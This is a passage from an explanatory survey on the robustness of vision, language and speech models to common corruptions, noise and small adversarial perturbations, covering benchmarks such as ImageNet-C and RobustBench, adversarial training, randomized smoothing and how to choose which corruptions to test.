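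Ordinary photographs don't record distances, so the researchers used another network to estimate them for ImageNet. To check realism, they compared their focus blur with a commercial image editor's, and a network's errors on the two had a correlation of 0.80. This is some evidence that their method imitates the editor's, but both blurs are artificial.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for corruptions as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C. They built 30 new ones, including sparkles, chequerboards and ripples, and kept the ten furthest from the ImageNet-C corruptions in a network's internal representation. They named the new set ImageNet-C̄ and adjusted its severities so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 made about as many errors on it as on ImageNet-C.

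Both benchmarks are still hard for small networks. *Later Is Better* (2026), a study on speeding up vision networks, tested two small networks at the highest severity. The networks classified 47 to 51 per cent of photographs correctly on ImageNet-C̄ and 41 to 43 per cent on the ImageNet version of the three-dimensional corruptions.

### Why gains on one benchmark may not carry over

Many attempts to improve robustness use data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies of the examples. Researchers usually leave out alterations that also appear in the test, but Mintun and colleagues showed that this precaution is not enough. Networks trained on small photographs that had been shifted, sheared or rotated did better on motion blur, although none had trained on blur. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each photograph, and overlaid shifted copies look much like motion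 blur. Altering colours did not help.

To measure the resemblance, they applied an alteration to a set of photographs and recorded the average change in the last hidden layer of a separately trained network. This gives a list of numbers v for each alteration. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

min over a of ‖v(a) − v̄(c)‖,

where a runs over 100,000 random alterations produced by the method, and v̄(c) is the average for the corruption. The formula uses the closest alteration instead of the average one because a few similar examples can be enough. When the researchers trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

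They then trained networks with 512 different combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so combinations closer to a corruption generally led to fewer errors on it. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should be smaller on ImageNet-C̄. The table shows the error rates of ResNet-50 trained with several published methods, and gives the improvement over ordinary training in brackets.

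| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (a learned choice of alterations) | 55.0% (3.1) | 55.7% (2.0) |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% (8.8) | 56.6% (1.1) |
| AugMix (random mixtures of alterations) | 49.2% (8.9) | 52.4% (5.3) |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% (17.1) | 48.3% (9.4) |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on a new set of corruptions Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth of its improvement, while AugMix keeps more than half. Five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on the new set, so greater difficulty alone does not explain the drop.

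A claim of general robustness therefore needs more support than a good score on one benchmark. ImageNet-C contains many pictures but only 15 kinds of corruption, so it provides a sample of 15 for judging how a network copes with a new kind. Even the choice of a few corruptions matters, since AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been within 0.2 points of ordinary training if two of the ten new corruptions had been left out. Mintun and colleagues recommend setting aside some dissimilar corruptions for a final test, as one does with test photographs. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 for this purpose.

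In these results, one simple alteration can protect against several corruptions that resemble it, and adding dissimilar alterations does little harm. An engineer who does not know which corruptions to expect can therefore use a broad mixture of alterations.

### What helps, and by how much

AugMix alters copies of a photograph in several random ways, blends them with the original, and penalises the network if its predictions for the original and the blends differ. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) collects published results for ResNet-50, which has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 per cent with ordinary training. AugMix combined with training on pictures in altered artistic styles lowers the error to 64.9 per cent, and PRIME, which chooses alterations for their variety, lowers it to 57.5 per cent. The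 original papers trained their networks in different ways, so differences of a few points mean little.

Larger and more varied training data also help. Kar and colleagues trained networks of one design to estimate surface orientation. Training on a diverse mixture of data instead of a single dataset lowered the error on three-dimensional corruptions, excluding changes of viewpoint, by 12 per cent. Training on the corruptions of ImageNet-C and then on three-dimensional ones reduced the error on out-of-focus pictures from the commercial editor by a further 37 per cent and hardly changed the error on ordinary photographs. Mintun and colleagues would expect this kind of gain because the training included a very similar focus blur, and it may not extend to other corruptions.

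Larger networks make fewer errors on corrupted images, but only up to a point if the training data stay the same. Among 35 networks trained only on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that the mean corruption error (mCE) fell steadily up to about 100 million weights and very little beyond that.

Another approach, test-time adaptation, adjusts the network while it is in use. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each unit's output and divide by a standard deviation, both recorded during training. Suppose a unit's output has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on clean photographs, but mean 8 and standard deviation 1 in fog. An output of 7 on a clean photograph becomes (7 − 5)/2 = 1. The corresponding output in fog is 9, which the recorded values turn into (9 − 5)/2 = 2. Recalculating the mean and standard deviation from a batch of foggy photographs brings the result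 back to (9 − 8)/1 = 1. This recalculation needs no labels.

Two versions of this method lower ResNet-50's mCE to 64.9 and 62.2 per cent. They need a batch of photographs with similar corruption, because a single photograph gives a poor estimate of the mean. The batch should also contain a normal mixture of classes. If it contains only stop signs, the adjustment may remove the features they share. MEMO needs only one photograph. It makes altered copies of the photograph and adjusts the weights until the average prediction for the copies is confident. Its mCE is 69.9 per cent, and the extra computation for every photograph makes it unsuitable for a car that has to react quickly.

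Removing noise from photographs before classifying them can make a network less accurate. When Hendrycks and Dietterich tried this, the mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1 per cent. The procedure probably also removed fine detail from photographs that had no noise.

### Typing and scanning errors

A small typing error can change a model's input a great deal, because a misspelt word often splits into different tokens from the correct one. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families with typing errors at rates of 10, 40 and 70 per cent. Qwen's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed at the 10 per cent rate. On mathematical word problems, its accuracy fell from about 40 per cent without errors to about 27 per cent at the highest rate.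 One misread quantity can make a calculation fail, even though the sentence usually still contains enough correct words to convey its general meaning.

Scanning and typing produce different errors. A program that reads printed pages confuses characters that look alike, such as "rn" and "m", while a typist tends to hit a neighbouring key. If 2 per cent of characters are wrong, independently of each other, a five-letter word contains an error with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent, by the same formula as for wrong cells in a row of data. The most dangerous errors leave a plausible text. If a scanner misses the decimal point in a dose of 1.5 milligrams, the dose becomes 15 milligrams, and no spelling check will flag it. Good results with typing errors are therefore weak evidence about scanned documents, which should be tested using real scans.

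### Background noise in speech

Engineers describe the loudness of background noise by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

10 log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 they are equal. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a program gets one word wrong and omits another in a ten-word sentence, the rate is 20 per cent.

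The type of disturbance matters for speech too. *PAREDA* (2026) is a set of recorded discussions in several accents. On its Australian speakers, the word error rate of OpenAI's Whisper service rose from about 18 to 23 per cent with added white noise, and to 26 per cent when the recordings were played 1.5 times faster. White noise is also a poor substitute for the background noise of a real room. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) uses eight everyday sounds at 10 decibels, including typing, a copy machine and other people talking.

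Noise can reverse the ranking of two systems. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares models that take speech directly with a cascade, in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a language model works from the text. In judging whether a spoken sentence was positive or negative, Gemini was right 90.4 per cent of the time without noise, 2 points more than the cascade. With many background voices, together as loud as the speaker (0 decibels), Gemini fell to 80.2 per cent, while the cascade lost only 2.6 points and was 5.6 points ahead. The paper attributes the cascade's smaller loss to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied recordings.

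Training with added noise helps here too. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) reports that it improved Whisper's recognition of Javanese and Sundanese, especially at low signal-to-noise ratios. The researchers tested with eight classes of sound excluded from training, so the test noise was unfamiliar to the model, provided that those classes also sound different from the ones used in training.

### What a sound test reports

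A test should report accuracy for each corruption at each severity, because an average can hide a complete failure. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ALIGN, which was highly accurate on clean pictures, fell almost to the level of guessing under mild noise when recognising people, while two similar models remained reliable. Severities need separate results because a higher setting is not always harder for a network. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, the mildest frosted-glass blur did more harm than the stronger ones.

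The report should also state the clean accuracy and the drop from it, because an mCE is hard to interpret without them. An mCE also depends on the baseline. Saxena and colleagues used Gemma 3 instead of AlexNet as the baseline on MMBench, so their best model's mCE of 62.9 per cent can't be compared with ResNeXt-101's mCE of 62.2 on ImageNet-C.

If a model answers questions about pictures, researchers should test it without the pictures too. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, removing the pictures lowered accuracy by only 12 points on average, compared with 47 on MMBench. So if accuracy drops only a little when the pictures are corrupted, this may mean only that the model did not need them. One model did slightly better with corrupted pictures, though this may be chance, since one point on that test is about five questions.

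Calibration is a separate matter from accuracy. A network is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right. To measure this, researchers sort the predictions into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

Σ (nₘ/n) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and n is the total. Suppose that a network classifies 1,000 foggy photographs. For 600 of them its average confidence is 90 per cent but only 70 per cent of its answers are right, and for the other 400 the figures are 50 and 45 per cent. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Wang and colleagues found that many modern networks are less well calibrated than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, although they make fewer mistakes. This matters if a system is supposed to hand doubtful cases to a person, because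 an overconfident network will hand over too few.

Finally, someone needs to check whether people can still recognise what the corrupted inputs show. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. The mCE gives that severity the same weight as the others, so part of the score may depend on how well a network guesses. Testing people on a sample of the corrupted inputs, without showing them the originals, would settle this. A network that gets 55 per cent right is doing about as well as could be expected if people can name only 60 per cent of the objects, but it is failing seriously if they can name 95 per cent.

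## Small input changes chosen to cause mistakes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a particular network err. For example, a ResNet-50 network labels a photograph of a hog "hog" with a probability of about 99.6 per cent. Vepakomma describes how changing each pixel by about one sixty-fourth, which people do not notice, makes the network give a different answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2013.

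Researchers define "small" with a norm, which measures the size of a change δ to a list of d numbers. The p-norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

When p = 2, the norm is the ordinary length of δ, written ℓ₂. As p grows, the norm approaches the size of the largest change to any single coordinate, written ℓ∞. A network f is robust at an input x within a limit ε if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ whose norm is at most ε.

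*Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual limits for CIFAR photographs, with pixel values between 0 and 1, as 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ₂. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing every number by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ₂ length of (8/255) × √3072 = 1.74, more than three times the ℓ₂ limit. But the ℓ₂ limit allows a single number to change by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. A network that resists all changes within one limit may therefore still fail on changes within the other.

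### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An adversary who can change every input by 0.01 raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the output, so together they add 1. If the signs of the changes are random instead, they mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The two sets of changes have the same size under either norm, but the chosen one has 100 times the effect. In general, this ratio grows with √d, where d is the number of inputs.

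If the inputs are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the output has a standard deviation of 1. Changing every input by a hundredth of its standard deviation can therefore move the output by a full standard deviation. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that this also explains why neural networks are vulnerable to small changes. Although a network is not linear, its output responds almost linearly to small enough changes to an input, with the slopes at that input acting as the weights.

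Vepakomma makes a rough estimate for the hog. Before its last layer, the network turns the photograph into 2,048 numbers, which we can scale to a total length of √2048, or about 45. For a probability of 99.6 per cent, the part of this length that points towards "hog" has to be only about 2.8, or a sixteenth of the total. The photograph itself changes by a sixty-fourth, so the layers need to magnify the relative change only fourfold, in the right direction, to cancel the evidence for "hog". (Vepakomma's own figure is 2.5-fold, apparently because one step of the calculation uses 3 for the score and the next uses it for the square of the score.)

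### Every input moves, but only a little

The adversary here may alter every input, so the fraction of contaminated inputs would have to be 100 per cent. Wasserstein contamination is a closer match because it limits the average distance that records move. If no input moves further than ε, the average distance is at most ε, but a limit on the average also allows a few very large moves.

The timing also differs from that of most contamination models. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain that robust statistics deals with corruption that happens before the analyst chooses the parameters, while distributionally robust optimization (DRO) deals with change that happens afterwards. DRO assumes that the training data are sound but that future data may come from a different distribution.

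DRO chooses the parameters θ that do best in the worst future it considers:

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[L(θ)],

where Q ranges over distributions close to the training data and E_Q is the average under Q. Blanchet and colleagues describe robust statistics as a minimum over both:

min over θ of min over Q of E_Q[L(θ)],

where Q now ranges over clean distributions that corruption could have turned into the observed data. The adversary has already moved, so the analyst can look for the most favourable explanation of what it did.

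DRO and the double minimum can move an estimate in opposite directions. Suppose nine records equal 0 and one equals 10. We estimate their centre under squared loss, and Q may shift up to a tenth of the probability between the two values. The ordinary mean is 1. DRO optimises for the case where 10 is twice as common and gives 2, while the double minimum treats the 10 as an error and gives 0. The estimate of 0 is better if the 10 is a typing error, but a planner may prefer 2 if the 10 is a correctly recorded flood.

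Zhu and colleagues point out that DRO thus tends to magnify outliers. If the adversary in the example could put its tenth of the probability anywhere, the worst-case loss would be infinite for every estimate. They show that limiting Q to well-behaved distributions restores resistance to outliers.

According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the double minimum reproduces many estimators from robust statistics. But *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) argues that this resemblance is its only justification, since picking the most favourable distribution offers no protection in itself.

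When some training labels are wrong and the network will also face adversarial perturbations, the two problems call for opposite treatment of high-loss examples.

### Adversarial training

The most common defence applies the DRO idea to each training example separately. Adversarial training looks for weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_w(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ).

For a linear model with absolute loss and an ℓ∞ limit, the inner maximum has an exact formula:

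|y − w·x| + ε Σ |wⱼ|.

The adversary can always choose the signs of its changes to increase the existing error, so training against it is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1, the shift calculated above. Blanchet and colleagues note that the LASSO and ridge regression, which also penalize the weights, are distributionally robust in a precise sense.

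No such formula exists for a neural network, so the computer has to search for the worst perturbation. For each batch of examples, it changes the inputs in several small steps that increase the loss while staying within the permitted range, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples. Danskin's theorem justifies this adjustment if the search has found the true maximum, because the slope of that maximum with respect to the weights is then the slope of the loss with the perturbation held fixed. But the search may miss the maximum, and the network may then learn to resist only the perturbations that this search finds.

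Adversarial training with ten search steps takes about eleven times as much computation per weight update as ordinary training. It also benefits from far more data. The network at the top of the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in the original training set.

Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 models on four leaderboards with ordinarily trained ones. Where published results existed for the same network design, the average loss in clean accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, 4.0 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ₂ limit, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The results for ordinarily trained models come from papers and software collections with different training procedures, so these differences do not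 isolate the effect of adversarial training.

Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues explained why in 2019 with an example like this one. One input is 1 or −1 and matches the correct label, also 1 or −1, 90 per cent of the time. Each of 10,000 other inputs has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9 per cent of the time. But an adversary who may change each input by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, making its sign wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. Such a small change can't flip the sign of the first input, so a robust classifier has to rely on that input, and its accuracy is limited to 90 per cent.

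This may not be true of photographs. Siedel and colleagues cite 2020 work that found that pictures of different classes in common image sets are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. If so, the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and limited data, although knowing that such a classifier exists does not give us a method for finding it.

### Randomized smoothing

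Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because an attacker may find a perturbation that the training search missed. Randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee in 2019, provides a certificate. The computer adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on many such noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ₂ length below

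R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof considers the worst possible network. The noisy photograph falls in the region of class A with probability 0.9. Among all regions with that probability, one that covers everything on one side of a flat boundary loses probability fastest as the photograph moves straight towards the boundary. This boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the photograph, so a move of 0.64 straight towards it reduces the probability of class A to exactly one half. Any shorter move leaves class A in the majority, whatever the real network is.

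The computer can only estimate p_A and p_B from samples, so it uses cautious bounds. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies, we can conclude only that p_A ≥ 0.993 at 99.9 per cent confidence, which limits the radius to 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies the limit rises to 1.9, but every prediction takes 100,000 runs of the network. A larger σ also increases the radius for given probabilities, but it hides more of the picture, so the gap between p_A and p_B shrinks.

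The certificate is much weaker for ℓ∞ changes. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of up to 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255, in every number of a CIFAR photograph. For an ImageNet photograph of the usual size, with about 150,000 numbers, this falls to 0.4/255. Like a voting certificate against planted records, the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the answer is correct and certified at a given radius.

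### Random noise of the same size

Random noise does much less harm than a chosen perturbation of the same length. Siedel and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-100 with six kinds of random noise too faint for people to notice, one of them with an ℓ₂ length of 0.5. The error rate rose from 23.2 per cent to an average of 26.1 per cent. On the easier CIFAR-10, an ordinary network has zero accuracy when an attacker chooses a perturbation with an ℓ₂ length of at most 0.5, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image networks.

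When Siedel and colleagues trained on random changes with an ℓ₂ length of 1, faint noise no longer increased the error rate, but the error rate on clean inputs rose to 24.8 per cent. This result provides little evidence about changes chosen to cause mistakes, and the researchers note that resistance to one kind of change does not necessarily carry over to the other.

A network's error rate under random noise can help estimate how far away its nearest mistake is. Suppose a network errs on 1 per cent of noisy copies of a CIFAR photograph when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, it lies 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original, while a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072 = 5.5 away. In 2019, Nic Ford and colleagues used this geometry to argue that we should expect adversarial examples for any network that makes some mistakes in noise.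 On this view, a network has to be almost perfect under much larger random noise before its nearest mistake is far away.

### Testing with attacks and with proofs

A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable at that input, but a failed one proves very little, because a stronger attack might succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. For one small network on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, these limits are close, at 32.64 and 32.24 per cent, but the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73 per cent.

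The choice of attack can change a network's measured accuracy considerably. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports an adversarially trained network with 52.0 per cent accuracy under a single-step attack and 44.4 per cent under a stronger, many-step attack. To make results comparable, researchers commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Some of these attacks follow the slope of the loss, and another uses only the network's outputs. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), nearly all networks without special training fall below 10 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack.

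As with bounded losses, a defence can make a network look robust by causing attacks that follow the slope of the loss to fail, for example if the loss is so jagged that its slope gives no useful direction. Four defences published in 2019 and 2020 have accuracies between 0 and 1.35 per cent on the leaderboard, hardly better than no defence.

RobustBench tries to avoid such cases by admitting only networks whose outputs generally have usable gradients, and which use no randomness and run no optimisation while making a prediction. According to its documentation, defences that break these rules often only hinder gradient-based attacks, except those with proofs, such as randomized smoothing.

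Even so, a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses specific to one defence. An adaptive attack is designed for the defence under test, with full knowledge of how it works. On the leaderboard, such attacks lowered one network's accuracy from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent and another's from 18.50 to 7.40. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences this way, although the inventors had tried to test most of them with adaptive attacks. RobustBench's maintainers consider adaptive tests valuable but too slow and too varied to standardise, so they run AutoAttack on every network and also record the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated.

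### The leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

Progress on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, was fast at first. An adversarially trained network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.0 per cent, and the best network from late 2020 reached 65.9 per cent. In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, the top network had a clean accuracy of 93.7 per cent and a robust accuracy of 73.7 per cent, so an attacker could still change about a fifth of its correct answers. That network dates from 2024, and Bunzel found in July 2026 that none of the four leaderboards had a newer model.

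The table gives the model with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on each of them, from Bunzel's comparison.

| Photographs | Limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

All four use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after adversarial training, and these figures may be too high. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, an adaptive attack lowered the figure from 75.3 to 73.1 per cent, which moved the model to second place. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists a different model as first on CIFAR-100, probably for the same reason.

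Because the leaderboard has no new entries, its figures describe networks from 2024 or earlier. Robustness may have improved since then without appearing there, since the leaderboard contains only the models that people submit.

### Do small norms describe a real threat?

Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down, and a spammer can write a new message. The usual limits on the size of a change apply when an attacker controls every pixel but must leave the picture looking unaltered, which is uncommon.

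Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Brightening a whole photograph by 10 per cent of the pixel range exceeds the 8/255 limit but rarely changes what people recognise. Siedel and colleagues say an exact threshold for imperceptible changes is difficult to justify, and cite calls for distance measures that better match human perception. *Beyond Accuracy* reports the criticism that AutoAttack alters images so much that a detector can easily find the changes. This criticism is weaker when the attacker knows about the detector and can search for changes that also evade it.

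Some changes within the limit may alter the right answer. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which presented the top CIFAR-10 network, estimated from a small test with people that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent, because some altered pictures no longer show their original class. If so, 100 per cent accuracy on these pictures is the wrong goal for a network.

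Defenders of small norms reply that a precise limit makes claims testable. It let researchers expose defences that did not work, which would have been much harder with a vague definition of a realistic attack. A network that fails under tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who may make both tiny and large ones, so resisting small changes is necessary, though far from sufficient, for resisting that attacker. RobustBench adds that training against small perturbations has other uses, such as making networks easier to interpret or adapt to new tasks, and it cites some evidence that the training also helps networks resist kinds of change not used in it.

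These replies justify studying small-norm perturbations and requiring networks to resist them as a minimum. A leaderboard score still does not measure security, because resistance transfers only partly between norms, and only partly from small perturbations to changes such as blur. A network with 74 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255 may still misclassify a sign with a sticker on it, and only a test with stickers would show whether it does.

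## Choosing which corruptions a network should resist

No network can resist every change to its data, and resisting some of them would be a mistake, because they alter the right answer. A network that reads road signs should ignore a sticker in the corner of a stop sign, but its output should change if workers replace the sign with "give way". An engineer choosing what to test can ask four questions about each corruption:

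- Does the right answer stay the same?
- Does the corruption occur, or does somebody have a reason to cause it?
- Does it do real harm?
- Can anyone measure resistance to it?

Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied similar criteria to pictures of handwritten digits in *MNIST-C*, keeping 15 of 31 corruptions according to four principles. Non-triviality means the corruption lowers the accuracy of current networks, and semantic invariance means people still see the same digit. Realism means a network could plausibly meet the corruption in use. Breadth means the set covers many kinds of failure without near-duplicates. A simple network's error rate rose from 0.8 to 8.8 per cent on the chosen set.

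These principles suit a benchmark for comparing networks. For one particular network in use, non-triviality is a poor substitute for harm. A rough measure of harm is

(inputs affected per year) × (rise in the error rate) × (cost of an error).

Suppose blur affects 1,000 X-rays a year and raises their error rate by 20 percentage points, causing 200 extra errors. A badly adjusted scanner that affects 30,000 X-rays and raises their error rate by only 2 points causes 600, although the blur would look ten times worse on a benchmark.

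Past frequency is a poor guide to how likely a deliberate corruption is, because attackers choose attacks that work and benefit them. The engineer also has to consider who would gain. For example, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2019 that insurance claims give some people a reason to alter medical images.

### When a corruption hides the answer

Whether a corruption changes the correct answer depends on the task as well as the image. Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers*, gives the example of a phone with a smashed screen. A network that classifies objects should still label it "phone", but a network that looks for defects should detect the crack.

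Blur on a chest X-ray is a harder case. A pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, may show only as a thin white line. If the line is one pixel wide and 20 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, a blur that averages over ten pixels leaves a band only 2 levels brighter, which a doctor may be unable to see. The same blur leaves the outline of the heart clear enough to identify an enlarged heart. The patient still has the pneumothorax, but a network that reported it from the blurred image would be guessing or relying on something other than the line.

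As with ordinary photographs, testing people can settle such cases, but here radiologists should judge each finding separately. It is fair to expect a network to resist a corruption only at severities where radiologists can still read the sign.

This check can change a test's conclusions. *DecisionRobust* (2026) is a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and pictures. Among its picture corruptions, lowering the resolution caused the second-most failures on every model. When the researchers counted only failures where the right answer had survived the corruption, it dropped below Gaussian noise on two of the models.

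Results for X-rays also differ by finding. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports the AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Electronic noise lowered the AUROC by 0.462 for fluid in the lungs, enough to bring even a perfect classifier close to guessing. It lowered the AUROC by only 0.123 for a partly collapsed lung, but that finding was exceptionally sensitive to quantum noise, which comes from having too few X-ray photons. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether the noise also hid the signs from doctors, in which case no better network could recover them.

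A network can also be too insensitive to changes in its input. Spratling cites evidence that adversarial training can make a network less sensitive to changes that turn one kind of object into another. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined networks from RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard and concluded that a network can meet a robustness standard even when its category boundaries differ substantially from people's. A test set should therefore include pairs of similar images with different correct labels.

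### How far resistance carries over

Training against some corruptions often does little for others. Mu and Gilmer trained their simple network on all but one of the 31 original corruptions and tested it on the one they had left out. On average, this training raised accuracy only from 90.4 to 91.7 per cent, whereas training on all 31 gave 98.0. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that training on blur or noise helped only with the corruption used in training, without harming performance on the other.

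Adversarial training can increase a network's error on both clean and corrupted images. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) report in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that it raised a ResNet-50's clean error from 23.9 to 46.2 per cent and its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 94.0. The corruption error for fog rose from 66 to 118, which is worse than the baseline, AlexNet, whose score is set at 100. Corruption error fell only for frosted glass and pixelation, by 3 and 5 points. On real blurry photographs, the error rate rose from 58.7 to 71.6 per cent.

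Much of this loss comes from the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on all photographs, corrupted or not. Its mCE of 94.0 corresponds to an average error rate of roughly 74 per cent on corrupted photographs, compared with 61 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50. Corruption added about 28 points to its error rate and 37 to the ordinary network's, but its error rate on uncorrupted photographs was so much higher that it still made more mistakes.

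Other studies disagreed about whether this conflict is general. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also found losses, but noted that two earlier studies had found gains. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, showed that the size of the training perturbations matters. With ordinary training, their network classified 74.6 per cent of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Adversarial training with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value raised this to 82.7 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. With the usual limit of 8/255, the network classified 73.8 per cent correctly, slightly worse than with ordinary training. On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, however, adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images by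 less than 1 point. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also found that small training perturbations worked best against corruptions.

The design of a network also affects its robustness. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models, some of them adversarially trained with a limit of 4/255. The table shows four designs, and its last two columns give accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to each other.

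| Network | mCE, ordinary training | mCE, adversarial training | Renditions, ordinary | Renditions, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 84.7 | 35.4% | 40.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 44.6 | 59.3 | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| ViT-S | 68.0 | 72.2 | 30.4% | 46.0% |
| ViT-B | 65.7 | 63.4 | 32.8% | 50.7% |

Adversarial training helped all four networks with renditions but only ViT-B with corruptions. The paper calls ViT the exception to the conflict, which is true of ViT's average over ten test sets, but the smaller ViT still got worse on ImageNet-C. Even ViT-B gained much less from adversarial training than from pretraining on a larger collection of photographs, which lowered the mCE to 42.5. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for changes of population, where adversarial training usually hurts but perturbations help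 in some circumstances.

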